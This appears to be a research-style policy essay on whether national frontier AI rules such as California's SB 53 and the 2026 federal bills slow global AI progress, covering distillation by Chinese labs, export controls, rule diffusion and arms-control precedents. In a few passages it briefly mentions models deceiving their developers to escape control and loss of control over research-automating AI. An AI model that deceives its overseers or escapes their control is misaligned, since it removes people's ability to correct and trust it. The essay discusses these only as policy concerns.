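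Those stranded chips matter more to the American advantage than the disputed safety rules do. An H200 performs about as many calculations per second as an H100, and Epoch AI's estimates imply that China had about 2 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025. Letting in another 600,000, which was Beijing's choice in this case, would increase that stock by 30 percent and cut a tenfold American advantage to about 7.7. A 2 percent compliance cost would cut the same tenfold advantage to 9.8.

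There is less agreement on how far export controls protect the lead. Kyle Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a congressional committee in April that the controls had slowed Chinese AI in the near term but had also pushed China into a national effort to make its own chips. Chinese chips made up 41 percent of the domestic market in 2025, whereas Nvidia alone held at least 90 percent before 2023. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from May, counters that China was spending heavily on chipmaking years before the controls and still can't make advanced chips in quantity.

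Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* is more skeptical. It notes that the gap between the two countries' best models shrank from 12–14 months to two or three months while the United States was tightening its controls. A large advantage in chips has therefore not produced an equally large advantage in models, but this doesn't prove that the controls failed, since the gap might have narrowed sooner without them.

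### If the leader slowed down on purpose

A deliberate slowdown, by contrast, would delay models by months or years. No country has tried one, so there is little direct evidence for the reasoning that follows.

If the United States paused AI development, Chinese developers might keep going and overtake it, even with fewer chips, because American developers would no longer be advancing. The Communist Party could also see the pause as a strategic opportunity. The Strange Loop Canon essay warns against counting on China's apparent lack of interest in superintelligence, because the Party has often redirected enormous sums once it saw such an opportunity.

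Chinese developers might instead slow down. Chan's testimony supports the view of China as a fast follower, and a country that moves fast mainly to avoid falling too far behind could ease off if the leader slowed. I would not expect every company to do so, since Moonshot, Alibaba and Z.ai also compete with one another for customers.

Restraint at home might also slow progress abroad, because foreign developers would have less to copy. How much they slowed would depend on how heavily they rely on the leading country's models, research or chips.

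Suppose Chinese developers start four months behind the Americans and keep up today's pace as long as they have a better American model to learn from. Once they catch up, they can pull ahead only as fast as they could advance unaided. The table uses a simple calculation based on these assumptions to show how far the world's best AI would advance in two years, measured in months of progress at today's pace. Without a slowdown, it would advance 24 months.

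| China's unaided speed, as a share of today's pace | United States halves its pace | United States stops |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 12 | 4 |
| 50% | 12 | 10 |
| 80% | 16.8 | 16 |
| 100% | 20 | 20 |

If China could manage only 20 percent of today's pace unaided, stopping American AI development would limit the world to four months of progress in two years. If China needed no help, stopping American development would delay global progress by only the four months China took to catch up, and a Chinese company would then have the best model. The United States can slow to China's unaided pace, but no further, without permanently losing its lead.

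The figures assume that China's rate of progress stays the same. It could rise if investors and researchers moved to the new leader, or if AI began to automate research in China. In the bottom rows, slower progress could still bring more risk, because the lead passes to companies whose models have had weaker safeguards.

### How much Chinese progress comes from copying

The best-documented form of copying is distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026), a Reuters investigation that drew on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, describes an example from 2024. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had another OpenAI model translate them, and assembled 10,750 examples in two languages. They then used these examples to further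 train an Alibaba model. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation is attractive because a developer pays for a difficult answer once and can then reuse it.

Just Security reports Anthropic's claim that three Chinese laboratories used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. In September 2026, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a joint advisory on this practice, known as distillation. It named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, and The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* adds that it listed the American models each had targeted. CyberScoop quotes the agencies as calling distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of these firms' development strategy.

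Copied text is a small share of what a model learns from. If each of the 16 million exchanges ran to 2,000 tokens, they would total 32 billion tokens, less than a thousandth of the 36 trillion that Alibaba used to train its Qwen3 models. Chinese models therefore can't be getting most of their general knowledge from distillation. Distillation could still matter greatly, because developers use such data late in training to teach particular skills, and a few thousand good examples can help a lot at that stage.

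An American official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed, but two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations called it one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. All three sources were anonymous, and each account suits the side it came from.

Chan gave reasons that are easier to check for thinking that distillation does not "fully explain" Chinese progress. DeepSeek published a method for reducing the computation a model needs to process long texts, which Z.ai then adopted. Moonshot developed another for texts of up to a million tokens. American researchers recognize these as real advances, and a company that only copied would have no reason to invent them. Chan also credited smuggled chips and rented foreign computing power. Relying on these is another kind of dependence, since much of that hardware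 is American.

But the Shanghai researchers themselves cautioned that too much distillation could leave developers waiting for others to make breakthroughs. According to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), White House science adviser Michael Kratsios has argued that the abilities of distilled models may not last.

In July 2026, *America First*, an essay in the newsletter MTS, observed that people who say a pause would let China win often also say that China progresses by copying American models. It suggested that if the copying claim is right, the United States might be able to slow frontier AI progress worldwide by itself, without a treaty. The essay calls this speculation and admits that its evidence is mostly "a few interesting tweets".

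*America First* also raises the possibility that American companies could release new abilities more slowly while continuing to develop them in private. Chinese companies would then have less to copy, and the United States would keep its lead. Slower release would help against dangers that come from public access, such as cyberattacks by criminals, but it would do little to address fears of losing control of AI that automates research, because that work would continue inside the companies, where outsiders can see least.

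### What would settle the matter

*America First* proposes measuring how much of a foreign model's ability comes from the public abilities of American models. The cleanest way would be to train the same model twice, once with American outputs in its data and once without, and compare the two on secret tests. Chinese companies could do this and may have done so, but they have little reason to publish the results.

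If followers depend heavily on access to American models, they should take longer to match models that companies hold back than models that are public. Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos Preview was a rough test of this. Z.ai reached similar cyber abilities within about five months, so it probably didn't need wide access to that model. This is weak evidence against heavy dependence, because Z.ai could have learned from other American models on sale in the meantime.

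A good measurement would also count help other than distillation. Chinese engineers can use American models to write code and run experiments, read American research, and learn from a rival's success that an approach is worth trying. Cutting off distillation would leave much of this in place. From the evidence, I think Chinese developers would slow down noticeably without American models to learn from, but would not stop. Nobody knows whether their unaided pace would be nearer 30 or 80 percent of today's, and the risk to the United States of slowing down alone depends on which it is.

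### Firms, computing and users that move

Restraint can also push AI development to places with looser rules. Firms have little to gain by leaving California to escape SB 53, because the New York and EU laws would still apply unless they also gave up their customers in those places. Leaving might save a company a percent or two of its training costs. A cap on what companies could build would give them a much stronger reason to leave, because moving could then be the only way to stay at the frontier.

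The evidence about how strict rules affect staffing is anecdotal. One reader disputed the Strange Loop Canon essay's concern about young researchers, replying that the strong researchers they knew wanted to build AGI with some care and that many had gone to Anthropic. Strict rules might attract some people and repel others.

Computing power has already moved in response to an AI rule, though the rule was an export control. American law restricted the sale of advanced chips to China but not remote access to them. Anthropic cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance now use this gap to train their flagship models on restricted chips in Southeast Asian data centers.

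On November 16, 2026, the government tried to close that gap with a rule requiring overseas data centers that serve companies from China and several other countries to identify their end users, as ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) adds that exporters will need new licenses for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with 90 days to comply. The same power over chips could help stop American companies from moving abroad to escape a domestic cap. But the rule came four years after the first controls on advanced chips in 2022, which is slow for anyone who expects AI to automate research by 2028.

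Users have also moved to Chinese models. Chan reports that Chinese models have overtaken American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, and that Airbnb's customer service relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen. Four of the six most-used models on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, were Chinese in April 2026, according to the Asia Society.

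Both sources attribute this to low prices and the freedom to download and adapt the models. Neither cites safety rules as a cause, and a cost of 1 or 2 percent could not account for much of a price difference. A tougher rule might drive customers to Chinese models. The June directive, which took two of Anthropic's models away from customers for 19 days, gave foreign businesses a reason to keep a downloaded Chinese model in reserve. If a slowdown held back the best American models for a year, many more would probably switch, and the regulated companies would lose revenue and influence over how people use AI.

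### A lead of one to two years

Anthropic proposes lengthening the American lead by slowing Chinese laboratories. Its paper *2028* argues that they stay close through two workarounds: getting restricted American chips and distilling American models. If the United States and its allies closed both, it "may be possible to lock in a 12-24 month lead". The two measures would reinforce each other, because distilling a model effectively also takes a lot of computing power.

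The company has an obvious commercial interest in this, because the measures it recommends would hold back its Chinese competitors, stop them from training on its products, and promote sales of American AI abroad. The paper presents the lead of 12 to 24 months as part of a scenario for 2028, in which China has to wait until 2029 or 2030 for abilities that American companies release that year. It doesn't derive the figure from a model or past data.

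Washington has since done some of what the paper asked, with the September advisory and the November rule on remote access. In early December the rule was less than three weeks old, too recent to have had much effect. But the broad lag of about three months would have to grow at least fourfold to reach Anthropic's range.

A lead that long would be valuable for safety. If outsiders lagged by 18 months, they would have a dangerous new ability for only six of its first 24 months, compared with 21 months if they lagged by three. Governments could base rules on evidence, and defenders could do work that takes about a year, such as developing a vaccine. Anthropic also expects that companies would face less pressure to skip safety steps, and that governments would be less likely to avoid regulation for fear of falling behind.

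Those benefits depend on how the leader uses the time. Even if every Chinese laboratory were two years behind, the leading American companies would still be racing one another. National rules can govern that race, and a longer lead would make them more effective because they would cover every company at the frontier for longer. With an 18-month lead, the United States could pause for six months and still be about a year ahead. The *2028* paper recommends tighter controls on China and more American exports, but it does not recommend such a pause.

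## Whether other governments copy national rules

A national law could affect developers in other countries if governments there used it as a template. If China adopted rules like California's, Chinese developers would have to follow them even without a treaty. Defenders of national rules often have something like this in mind.

One government's rules can spread when legislators elsewhere copy the text, or when a company follows one strict law everywhere because that is cheaper than running its business in two ways. Similar laws can also appear independently, if several governments each write down what the leading companies already do. A law that resembles SB 53 should therefore not be counted as an effect of SB 53 if the other government would have passed it anyway.

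### How California's text spread

New York is the clearest case of copying, because its legislators had already passed a different text, the RAISE Act, in June 2025, three months before Governor Newsom signed California's SB 53. CSIS reports that earlier versions of the act covered models that cost at least $100 million in computing to train, with a lower threshold of $5 million for distilled models, and would have barred developers from deploying high-risk models in the state.

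In January 2026, legislators introduced the amendment that Governor Hochul had demanded, and by March it had brought New York's text into line with California's. In *The new frontier*, Botero and Zweifel-Keegan call this "a remarkably rapid example of the Sacramento Effect". Some differences remained. New York's act, for example, lacks California's protections for whistleblowers.

New York weakened its law by copying a more lenient state. The law lost its ban on deploying high-risk models and its lower threshold for distilled models. People who hope that national rules will become templates usually expect the reverse, with lax governments catching up to strict ones.

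Illinois followed in July 2026 with a law that has the same structure and adds a yearly audit. A Massachusetts bill, S. 2630, uses California's compute and revenue thresholds but had not passed when CSIS finished its analysis in June. Michigan's H.B. 4668 is less like SB 53. It would cover a developer that spent more than $5 million on computing for a model and more than $100 million on all its models over the previous year. It would also require outside audits but let developers decide whether and how to report incidents. CSIS thinks the bill may become more like California's law if it advances, because SB 53 seems to have had a "lock-in effect" on later bills.

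### What nine frameworks have in common

CSIS compared six state bills, including the vetoed SB 1047, with the safety chapter of the EU's code, the voluntary Seoul commitments and a proposal by Anthropic. All nine would have developers write a safety framework, assess their models' risks, take steps to reduce them, and publish the framework, often with redactions. All except Anthropic's proposal also call for protecting model weights from theft.

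The nine differ much more over what they cover:

- **Who has duties.** California and New York regulate only developers. SB 1047 would also have regulated auditors and the companies that rent out computing power.
- **Which models count.** Using Epoch AI's estimates from May 2026, CSIS counted three models above the American line of 10^26 operations and about fifteen more between that and the EU's 10^25. On those figures, the EU's line catches six times as many models.
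- **Which risks count.** The American bills concentrate on weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and serious crimes committed with little human control, and most now add loss of control. The EU's code adds societal risks, such as large-scale manipulation.
- **How much harm counts.** The American bills define catastrophic risk by mass casualties or very large losses, whereas in the EU one death can be a serious incident.

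The most demanding bills failed and those close to what companies already did passed, as one would expect if industry practice were the common source. CSIS doubts that the similarities come from the EU exporting its rules, and argues that the American and European frameworks evolved together. President Biden's 2023 executive order introduced the threshold of 10^26 operations that most state bills use, and the order was also a benchmark for the Europeans negotiating the AI Act. Yoshua Bengio, a prominent AI researcher, campaigned for SB 1047 and then chaired one of the groups that drafted the EU's code. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford was a vice chair of another group and helped write the report on frontier AI that Newsom commissioned after his veto. Mostly the same companies lobbied in each place.

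New York's amendment is good evidence of copying, but the broader resemblance between American and European rules is not. A law that only mirrors industry practice can still make a difference within its jurisdiction, because it requires careless companies to follow practices that careful ones adopted voluntarily.

### Outside audits as a test

Requirements that companies resist are a better test of whether strict rules spread than requirements they already meet. New York's original bill would have required developers to hire outside evaluators, but legislators removed that duty after fierce opposition from industry. California's legislators added a similar duty to SB 53 in July 2025 and removed it before the final vote.

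Illinois kept its audit requirement, which did not come from the final text of SB 53, since that text doesn't require audits. Legislators in Illinois and Michigan had already introduced bills with audits by the time Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group for AI safeguards, criticized SB 53 for lacking one. The EU's code falls between the two, requiring outside evaluation unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company cannot find a qualified evaluator.

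A strict provision survived in one of three states, which shows that such provisions can survive but not that they usually do. Illinois has had its law for only five months, so it is too early to tell whether California and New York will follow.

The idea has spread more through bills than through enacted laws. A draft federal bill from June 2026 would make large developers hire a licensed "independent verification organization" within a year of enactment and every six months after that. The verifier would judge whether a company's safeguards are adequate, which goes beyond the compliance check in Illinois. CSIS writes that Virginia and Connecticut had recently enacted this model, but the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* reports that Virginia dropped its licensing scheme and ordered a study instead.

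### The federal bills of 2026

That draft is the Great American AI Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released on June 4. Its frontier provisions come largely from the three state laws. It has the same compute threshold, the same $500 million revenue cutoff for large developers, and California's deadlines for reporting incidents.

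The draft also fully exempts developers with $50 million or less in revenue. Its definition of a critical safety incident would no longer require that anyone be hurt, so the theft of a leading model's weights would probably count by itself. But the Future of Privacy Forum notes that the draft leaves out cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape control, the only kind of incident that SB 53 covers before anyone is harmed.

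In exchange, states could not regulate AI model development for three years. Trahan's office said the laws in California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", but Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) points out that the bill does not distinguish this from preemption.

On July 23 Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced the frontier part of the draft as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. It keeps the licensed verifiers for "very large" developers. According to BillTrack50, a legislative tracking service, it would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development or deployment of a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. None of the state laws gives an official that power. Violating this provision would carry a penalty of up to $10 million per violation per day, and willful violations would be a crime, according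 to a summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026). The developer could demand a quick hearing at which the government would have to justify its order. The provision would also be the only way for a federal official to restrict a frontier model because of such a risk, which might prevent a repeat of the improvised export directive of June 2026.

Republican senators John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar were in talks on a draft bill that took a different approach, according to a Reuters account relayed in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The bill would require developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophes. It would also let the government block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, though companies could challenge such a decision in federal court.

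| | Great American AI Act | FRONTIER Act | Senate draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| First public | Discussion draft, June 4 | Introduced July 23 | Press reports, September; no text by mid-month |
| Main debt to the states | Frameworks, transparency reports, incident reports, thresholds | Frameworks, audits, incident reports | Little from the laws that passed |
| Main addition | Licensed verifiers every six months | Emergency orders to suspend a model | Duty of care; power to block a release |
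| Effect on state laws | Three-year bar on regulating model development | Bars new duties on catastrophic risk | Would override them |
| Position in early December | Not enacted | Not enacted | Not enacted; talks stalled in September |

Failed bills can evidently serve as templates for other bills too, since provisions that failed in the states have reappeared in Congress. The Senate's power to block a release resembles the ban that New York dropped. A bill from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran would require a "kill switch" in powerful models, an idea that state legislators abandoned after SB 1047.

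None of this has become law. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported in mid-September that no bill had enough support to move. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none of the eleven had reached the House floor. Two weeks later, Cruz and Klobuchar said there would be no committee action before the election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

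Bills that Congress has not passed expire when the new Congress meets in January 2027. Democrats will then control both chambers, and *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) suggests this could bring a federal standard. But *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londono, 2026) notes that any bill could be vetoed by an administration that wants light regulation. Even if a federal law passed, it would mostly add to the duties of American companies that the states can already regulate. It could make those companies' conduct safer without restricting a laboratory in Beijing.

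### When the template is weak

Americans for Responsible Innovation calls SB 53 a good first step but thinks it would be "woefully inadequate" as a federal standard. The group objects that the law includes no systematic way to check whether companies keep their promises and sets no minimum for what they must promise. In principle, a company could publish a framework saying it does almost nothing about catastrophic risk because it considers the risk unimportant. The law also gives officials no emergency powers, even if a company finds that a model already in use is dangerous.

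The group also complains that federal law is slower to update than state law. California's legislature passes hundreds of bills a year and can fix a law that falls behind the technology, while Congress can take years to amend a statute even when most members agree it needs changing. A minimal law that works tolerably in one state could therefore become a lasting obstacle at the federal level, especially if it also stopped states from going further. Brad Carson, the group's president, told Roll Call that the Great American AI Act would turn the current floor on state legislation into a federal ceiling.

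New York's experience supports the objection. When the group criticized SB 53, it said the original RAISE Act was the better model, partly because that bill required reasonable safeguards. Within months, New York had adopted California's approach instead.

Industry practice may also not be good enough to copy. CSIS cites a rating by the group SaferAI in which the best company scored 34 percent for risk management, and a 2025 index in which only three of seven companies reported substantive testing for dangerous abilities such as helping with bioterrorism. A law modeled on those companies' practices could omit most of what managing the risk requires, even if a dozen countries adopted it.

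Defenders of thin laws can reply that the first version creates something to build on. Giving an existing office another power is easier than creating the office during a crisis. SB 53 gave California a channel for incident reports and a duty to review its definitions every year. New York now has an office that can make rules. Illinois added audits to the same basic plan about nine months after Newsom signed SB 53, and the FRONTIER Act would add the emergency powers that Americans for Responsible Innovation asked for.

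Supporters of the FRONTIER Act also think its design would keep it from becoming outdated. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, argues that licensing verifiers lets assessment methods change without a new law. Fathom, an organization that promotes independent verification, makes the same argument and adds that the government could revoke a bad verifier's license. Licensing would help with outdated tests, but verifiers may be reluctant to fail the AI companies they depend on for income.

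Whether a limited law can lead to stronger rules depends mostly on whether it lets other governments add to it. The Institute for Law & AI concluded that the Great American AI Act should not pass as written, but that a similar bill with narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers would be "an excellent first step". That seems right, because California's law did not stop Illinois from requiring audits, whereas a federal law with a three-year bar on state rules could have. For people who expect AI to automate research by 2028, such a bar would cover the whole period that matters.

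### The Brussels effect

The EU has long set rules that companies also follow elsewhere, a pattern the legal scholar Anu Bradford named the "Brussels effect". In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Charlotte Siegmann and Markus Anderljung asked whether the AI Act, then a draft, would have the same effect. They expected some de facto effect, in which companies apply EU rules to products they sell abroad, and some de jure effect, in which other governments adopt similar laws.

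Companies are more likely to follow one market's rules worldwide, known as a de facto effect, when that market is large, when they cannot escape the rules by moving, and when selling two versions of a product costs more than making every version comply. Siegmann and Anderljung thought this was especially plausible for some high-risk systems from large American companies. But they wrote before the EU added its duties for general-purpose models, so their forecast was mainly about products such as hiring software and medical devices.

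Frontier models meet some of these conditions. Training one costs so much that a company is unlikely to train a separate model for Europe. Any safety measure built in during training would therefore benefit users everywhere. Filters, monitoring and release dates are much easier to vary by country. A company can also withhold a model from a market, as Meta did in 2024 when it kept its multimodal Llama models out of the EU, citing unpredictable regulation.

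Transparency rules also have effects abroad, because people in Delhi and Beijing can read the framework a company publishes to satisfy California. The EU's code has less of this effect because its detailed reports go mainly to the AI Office. The Brussels effect, like the EU's direct power over foreign companies, depends on companies wanting European customers, so a Chinese developer that can do without them has little reason to comply.

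No well-documented case has emerged of a foreign legislature copying SB 53. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, is the closest in content. It covers many other uses of AI, but it also requires developers of models trained with at least 10^26 operations to identify and reduce risks. South Korea's legislature passed it in December 2024, nine months before SB 53 became law, so it cannot have copied California. The threshold the two laws share appears to come from Biden's executive order.

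### What China's rules require

China's main binding rules for generative AI predate the laws China might have copied. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services took effect in August 2023, before the EU had agreed on its AI Act. On paper, they are stricter than anything in California, because a company must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm before it offers the public a service that could influence opinion or mobilize people.

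However, the rules have a different purpose. In February 2024, China's cybersecurity standards committee published a technical standard to guide these assessments. It lists 31 risks, most of which concern forbidden political content, discrimination, unfair business practices and personal rights. A company has to test its model with a bank of at least 2,000 questions, and at least 90 percent of a sample of the answers must be acceptable. A model could pass even if it were very good at finding software vulnerabilities. The Interim Measures also exempt organizations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China, so they would not cover a model that a company used only for its own research.

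Other Chinese documents address concerns closer to Western ones. Version 2.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework, which Chinese standards and cybersecurity bodies issued on September 15, 2025, discusses the misuse of AI to make weapons and the danger of losing control of AI. But the framework is guidance and carries no penalties. It was issued two weeks before Newsom signed SB 53, so any similarities between the two didn't come from China copying the California law.

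Industry practice is one likely source. Zhipu, now called Z.ai, signed the Seoul commitments in 2024. That December, seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, made similar voluntary promises through a national industry alliance. Among other things, they promised to test their models for weaknesses and to be more open about the models. Tests of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 by Fasano and colleagues showed that these promises have not yet produced comparable safeguards.

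None of these Chinese measures requires a developer to publish a plan for catastrophic risks or to tell officials when a model deceives the people controlling it. California's text has so far not spread to China, the country whose conduct matters most to the argument that national rules cannot be enough. This is to be expected if CSIS is right about why Western rules converged, because the companies and experts who shaped those rules have far less influence in Beijing. Chinese officials may still adopt rules against catastrophic risks, and the 2025 framework suggests that some take the subject seriously, but their reason for adopting such rules would probably be fear of their own developers' models.

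## Whether national rules help or hinder an international agreement

American or European laws might affect China even if it never copies them, because they could make a treaty easier to reach. Defenders of national rules say that a government that already regulates its own developers negotiates with more credibility, better information and fewer opponents at home. Critics reply that a government that has already restrained its companies has nothing left to offer in return for concessions.

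### How a domestic law could lead to a treaty

A national law can make a government's requests to other countries more credible. If Washington asked Beijing to limit training runs while American companies did as they liked, Chinese officials could reasonably suspect that it wanted only China to slow down. Accepting a limit first would be evidence of good faith, and the more the limit cost American companies, the stronger that evidence would be. SB 53 probably adds no more than a percent or two to the cost of a model, so Chinese officials can learn very little from it about whether the United States would accept a cap.

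Enforcing a national law can also produce the records and trained inspectors that a treaty would need. To check a limit on AI development, inspectors have to know how many chips a company has, what it trained on them and when. A country whose officials have collected these facts for years could start checking compliance with an agreement much sooner than one starting from nothing.

Negotiators can also borrow a law's wording. Several state laws already use the threshold of 10^26 operations from President Biden's executive order, and lawyers have had time to find its gaps.

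Companies that already comply with a rule have less reason to oppose a treaty containing it. They may even lobby for the treaty, since it would bind their foreign competitors too.

The objection about bargaining applies mainly to caps. Suppose the United States limited the size of its companies' training runs without asking for anything in return. In a prisoner's dilemma, China would benefit from the added safety and keep racing, but in a trust game, the cap could persuade China that it is safe to hold back. A government unsure which game it is in could pass a cap that takes effect only once named foreign governments adopt one too. Neither the state laws nor the EU's AI Act contains such a condition. The objection mostly doesn't apply to transparency rules, because they give up little that a rival would make concessions to get.

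Another objection is that a company's reports to its own government don't prove to a rival government that the company has followed the rules. From 2028, an auditor in Illinois will certify that a company has followed its safety framework, but officials in Beijing would have no reason to trust an auditor whom the company pays and whose full report only Americans can read.

National rules could also hinder an agreement by becoming a substitute for it. Chatham House, a London think tank, sees no reason for Washington to bind American AI companies by treaty when it could pass its own laws instead. But this reasoning only works for risks from American developers, because regulating them wouldn't address the risks from a model built in Beijing.

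### Biological weapons

On November 25, 1969, President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons and ordered the American stockpile destroyed, without requiring anything from the Soviet Union. In April 1972, both countries signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing, producing and stockpiling such weapons.

The order of events suggests that Nixon's renunciation helped. The Soviet Union had insisted that any treaty also cover chemical weapons, which the United States would not accept, but it dropped this demand in March 1971, after the renunciation. Nixon's decision also made it easier for American diplomats to argue for a separate ban, since their own country had already given up biological weapons. But the text did not come from American policy, because Britain had proposed a convention on biological weapons in July 1969, four months before Nixon's announcement.

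The United States also did not give up much by renouncing biological weapons. Nixon's advisers saw little military use for them in a country with nuclear weapons, and they worried that American research would show poorer countries how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction. The weapons' low military value made it easy for Nixon to act alone, and it probably made it easier for other governments to sign the treaty. The American decision may therefore have contributed less to the treaty than it seems.

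The Soviet Union then broke the treaty. Soon after signing, it set up Biopreparat, which hid weapons research inside a civilian pharmaceutical business. The Soviet program came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed tainted meat, and Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted the truth only in 1992. The treaty had no inspectors who could have exposed the program.

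Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat scientist who moved to the United States, wrote in his memoir *Biohazard* (1999) that he and his colleagues had not believed Nixon's announcement and assumed the Americans had merely hidden their program better. The United States had stopped, publicly and at some expense, but this failed to convince the people whose behavior mattered most. That is good evidence for the objection that restraint without outside inspection proves little to a rival.

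### Aerosols and the ozone layer

In 1978 the United States banned most aerosol sprays that used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), after chemists found that these gases could destroy the ozone layer. In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. Later amendments turned this into a phase-out, and every member of the United Nations has joined the protocol.

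The ban did not lead directly to a treaty, though it is the favorite example of people who think national rules lead to treaties. World production of CFCs fell for a few years, then rose again as factories used more of them in refrigerators, foam and solvents. In the early 1980s the United States and a few allies proposed a worldwide ban on CFC aerosols. The European Community, which had capped its factories' capacity to produce CFCs, proposed a similar cap for the treaty. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, pointed out in *Ozone Diplomacy* (1991) that each side wanted a treaty that would require nothing new of itself. The talks produced only a framework convention in 1985, with no controls.

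A national law that has been tested in practice can also divide negotiators if each government brings a different one. This could easily happen with AI, because American states regulate catastrophic risks while China's binding rules for generative AI concentrate on forbidden content. If each country insisted on exporting its own approach, an agreement could require very little new safety work from either.

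American companies did change sides, but the threat of another national rule probably mattered more than the old one. A lawsuit had forced the Environmental Protection Agency to decide by late 1987 whether to regulate CFCs further. American producers had already lost their aerosol business while European rivals kept theirs, and did not want to face a second rule alone. In September 1986 their lobbying group endorsed international limits, and DuPont, the world's largest producer, soon did the same. The change also had other causes, including British scientists' 1985 report of the Antarctic ozone hole and the fact that DuPont had reason to think it could sell substitutes.

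The Montreal Protocol also illustrates the bargaining objection. It measured cuts from each country's consumption in 1986, so the United States got no credit for restricting CFC aerosols in 1978. A country that had waited could make the same easy cuts after 1986 and count them toward its target. If governments expect a future AI treaty to use current activity as its baseline, each has a reason to expand its AI activity before the treaty is signed. They could avoid this by agreeing early on a baseline date in the past.

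### Nuclear tests

National restraint can also fail to produce an international agreement. The Soviet Union announced in March 1958 that it would stop nuclear tests, just after finishing a series of them. The United States and Britain completed their own tests and stopped that autumn, when talks on a permanent ban began in Geneva. After two final Soviet tests in early November, none of the three countries tested for almost three years, but they did not agree on a treaty in that time.

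On August 30, 1961, the Soviet Union announced that it would resume nuclear testing, and it tested a bomb two days later. By early November it had conducted more than 50 tests, including the largest explosion ever made. A series like that takes months to prepare, so Soviet engineers had been preparing while the moratorium was still in force. The United States resumed underground testing within two weeks of the first Soviet test.

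The moratorium was a set of parallel promises that each country could withdraw in a day. The Soviet halt from August 1985 to February 1987 was more one-sided, because Mikhail Gorbachev kept extending it while the United States went on testing. It didn't bring a treaty either, but in 1986 Soviet officials let private American scientists install earthquake sensors near the main Soviet test site. Their findings about detecting explosions were useful whether or not the United States stopped testing.

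The three nuclear powers reached a treaty in August 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis had frightened them. It banned tests in the air, in space and under water, where each country could detect another's explosions from abroad. It left out underground tests because the two sides could not agree on how many inspections they would need to tell small explosions from earthquakes. The governments therefore banned only the tests they could check. The earlier moratorium may have made the idea of a ban familiar, but it had collapsed two years before the treaty and probably contributed little else.

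The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty suggests that keeping something to trade can work better than giving it up first. NATO had offered to negotiate over new American missiles in Europe, but when it began deploying them in 1983, the Soviet Union walked out of the talks. Four years later, the United States agreed to eliminate its missiles in exchange for the elimination of a larger number of Soviet ones, with inspections on both sides. The parallel with AI is imperfect, because a missile in storage is unlikely to cause a disaster by itself. A government that let its AI companies race so that it had something to trade would be taking the risk it hoped to remove.

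### The talks between Washington and Beijing

American and Chinese officials have discussed AI on and off since 2023. *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (Camp and Bachman, 2025), a paper from the American weapons laboratory Sandia, describes the results of the early talks as modest. The two governments held their first official meeting on AI in Geneva in 2024. That November, President Biden and President Xi agreed to avoid giving AI control of nuclear weapons.

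Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Washington in September 2026. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that they agreed to set up a dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits, with a meeting by November, and a channel for communicating about serious incidents. The White House now uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, so the dialogue's title does not imply that the two countries are discussing AI far beyond human ability. *Urgent* (2026), a bulletin from China's state news agency Xinhua, confirms both the dialogue and the channel.

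The United States and China did not agree to limit anything. An Associated Press report, ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), says the summit produced no major breakthroughs and the one-page Chinese statement gave few details. ChinaTechNews.com's *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) says the dialogue included no commitment to slow AI development. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that the two governments had not said which incidents would justify an alert, who would staff the channel, or what would happen after a warning.

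The presidents met again in Shenzhen on November 19, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. According to IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026), Trump told the gathering that his government opposed anything that would "control and stifle SI", though he also said its bad elements needed careful management. Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

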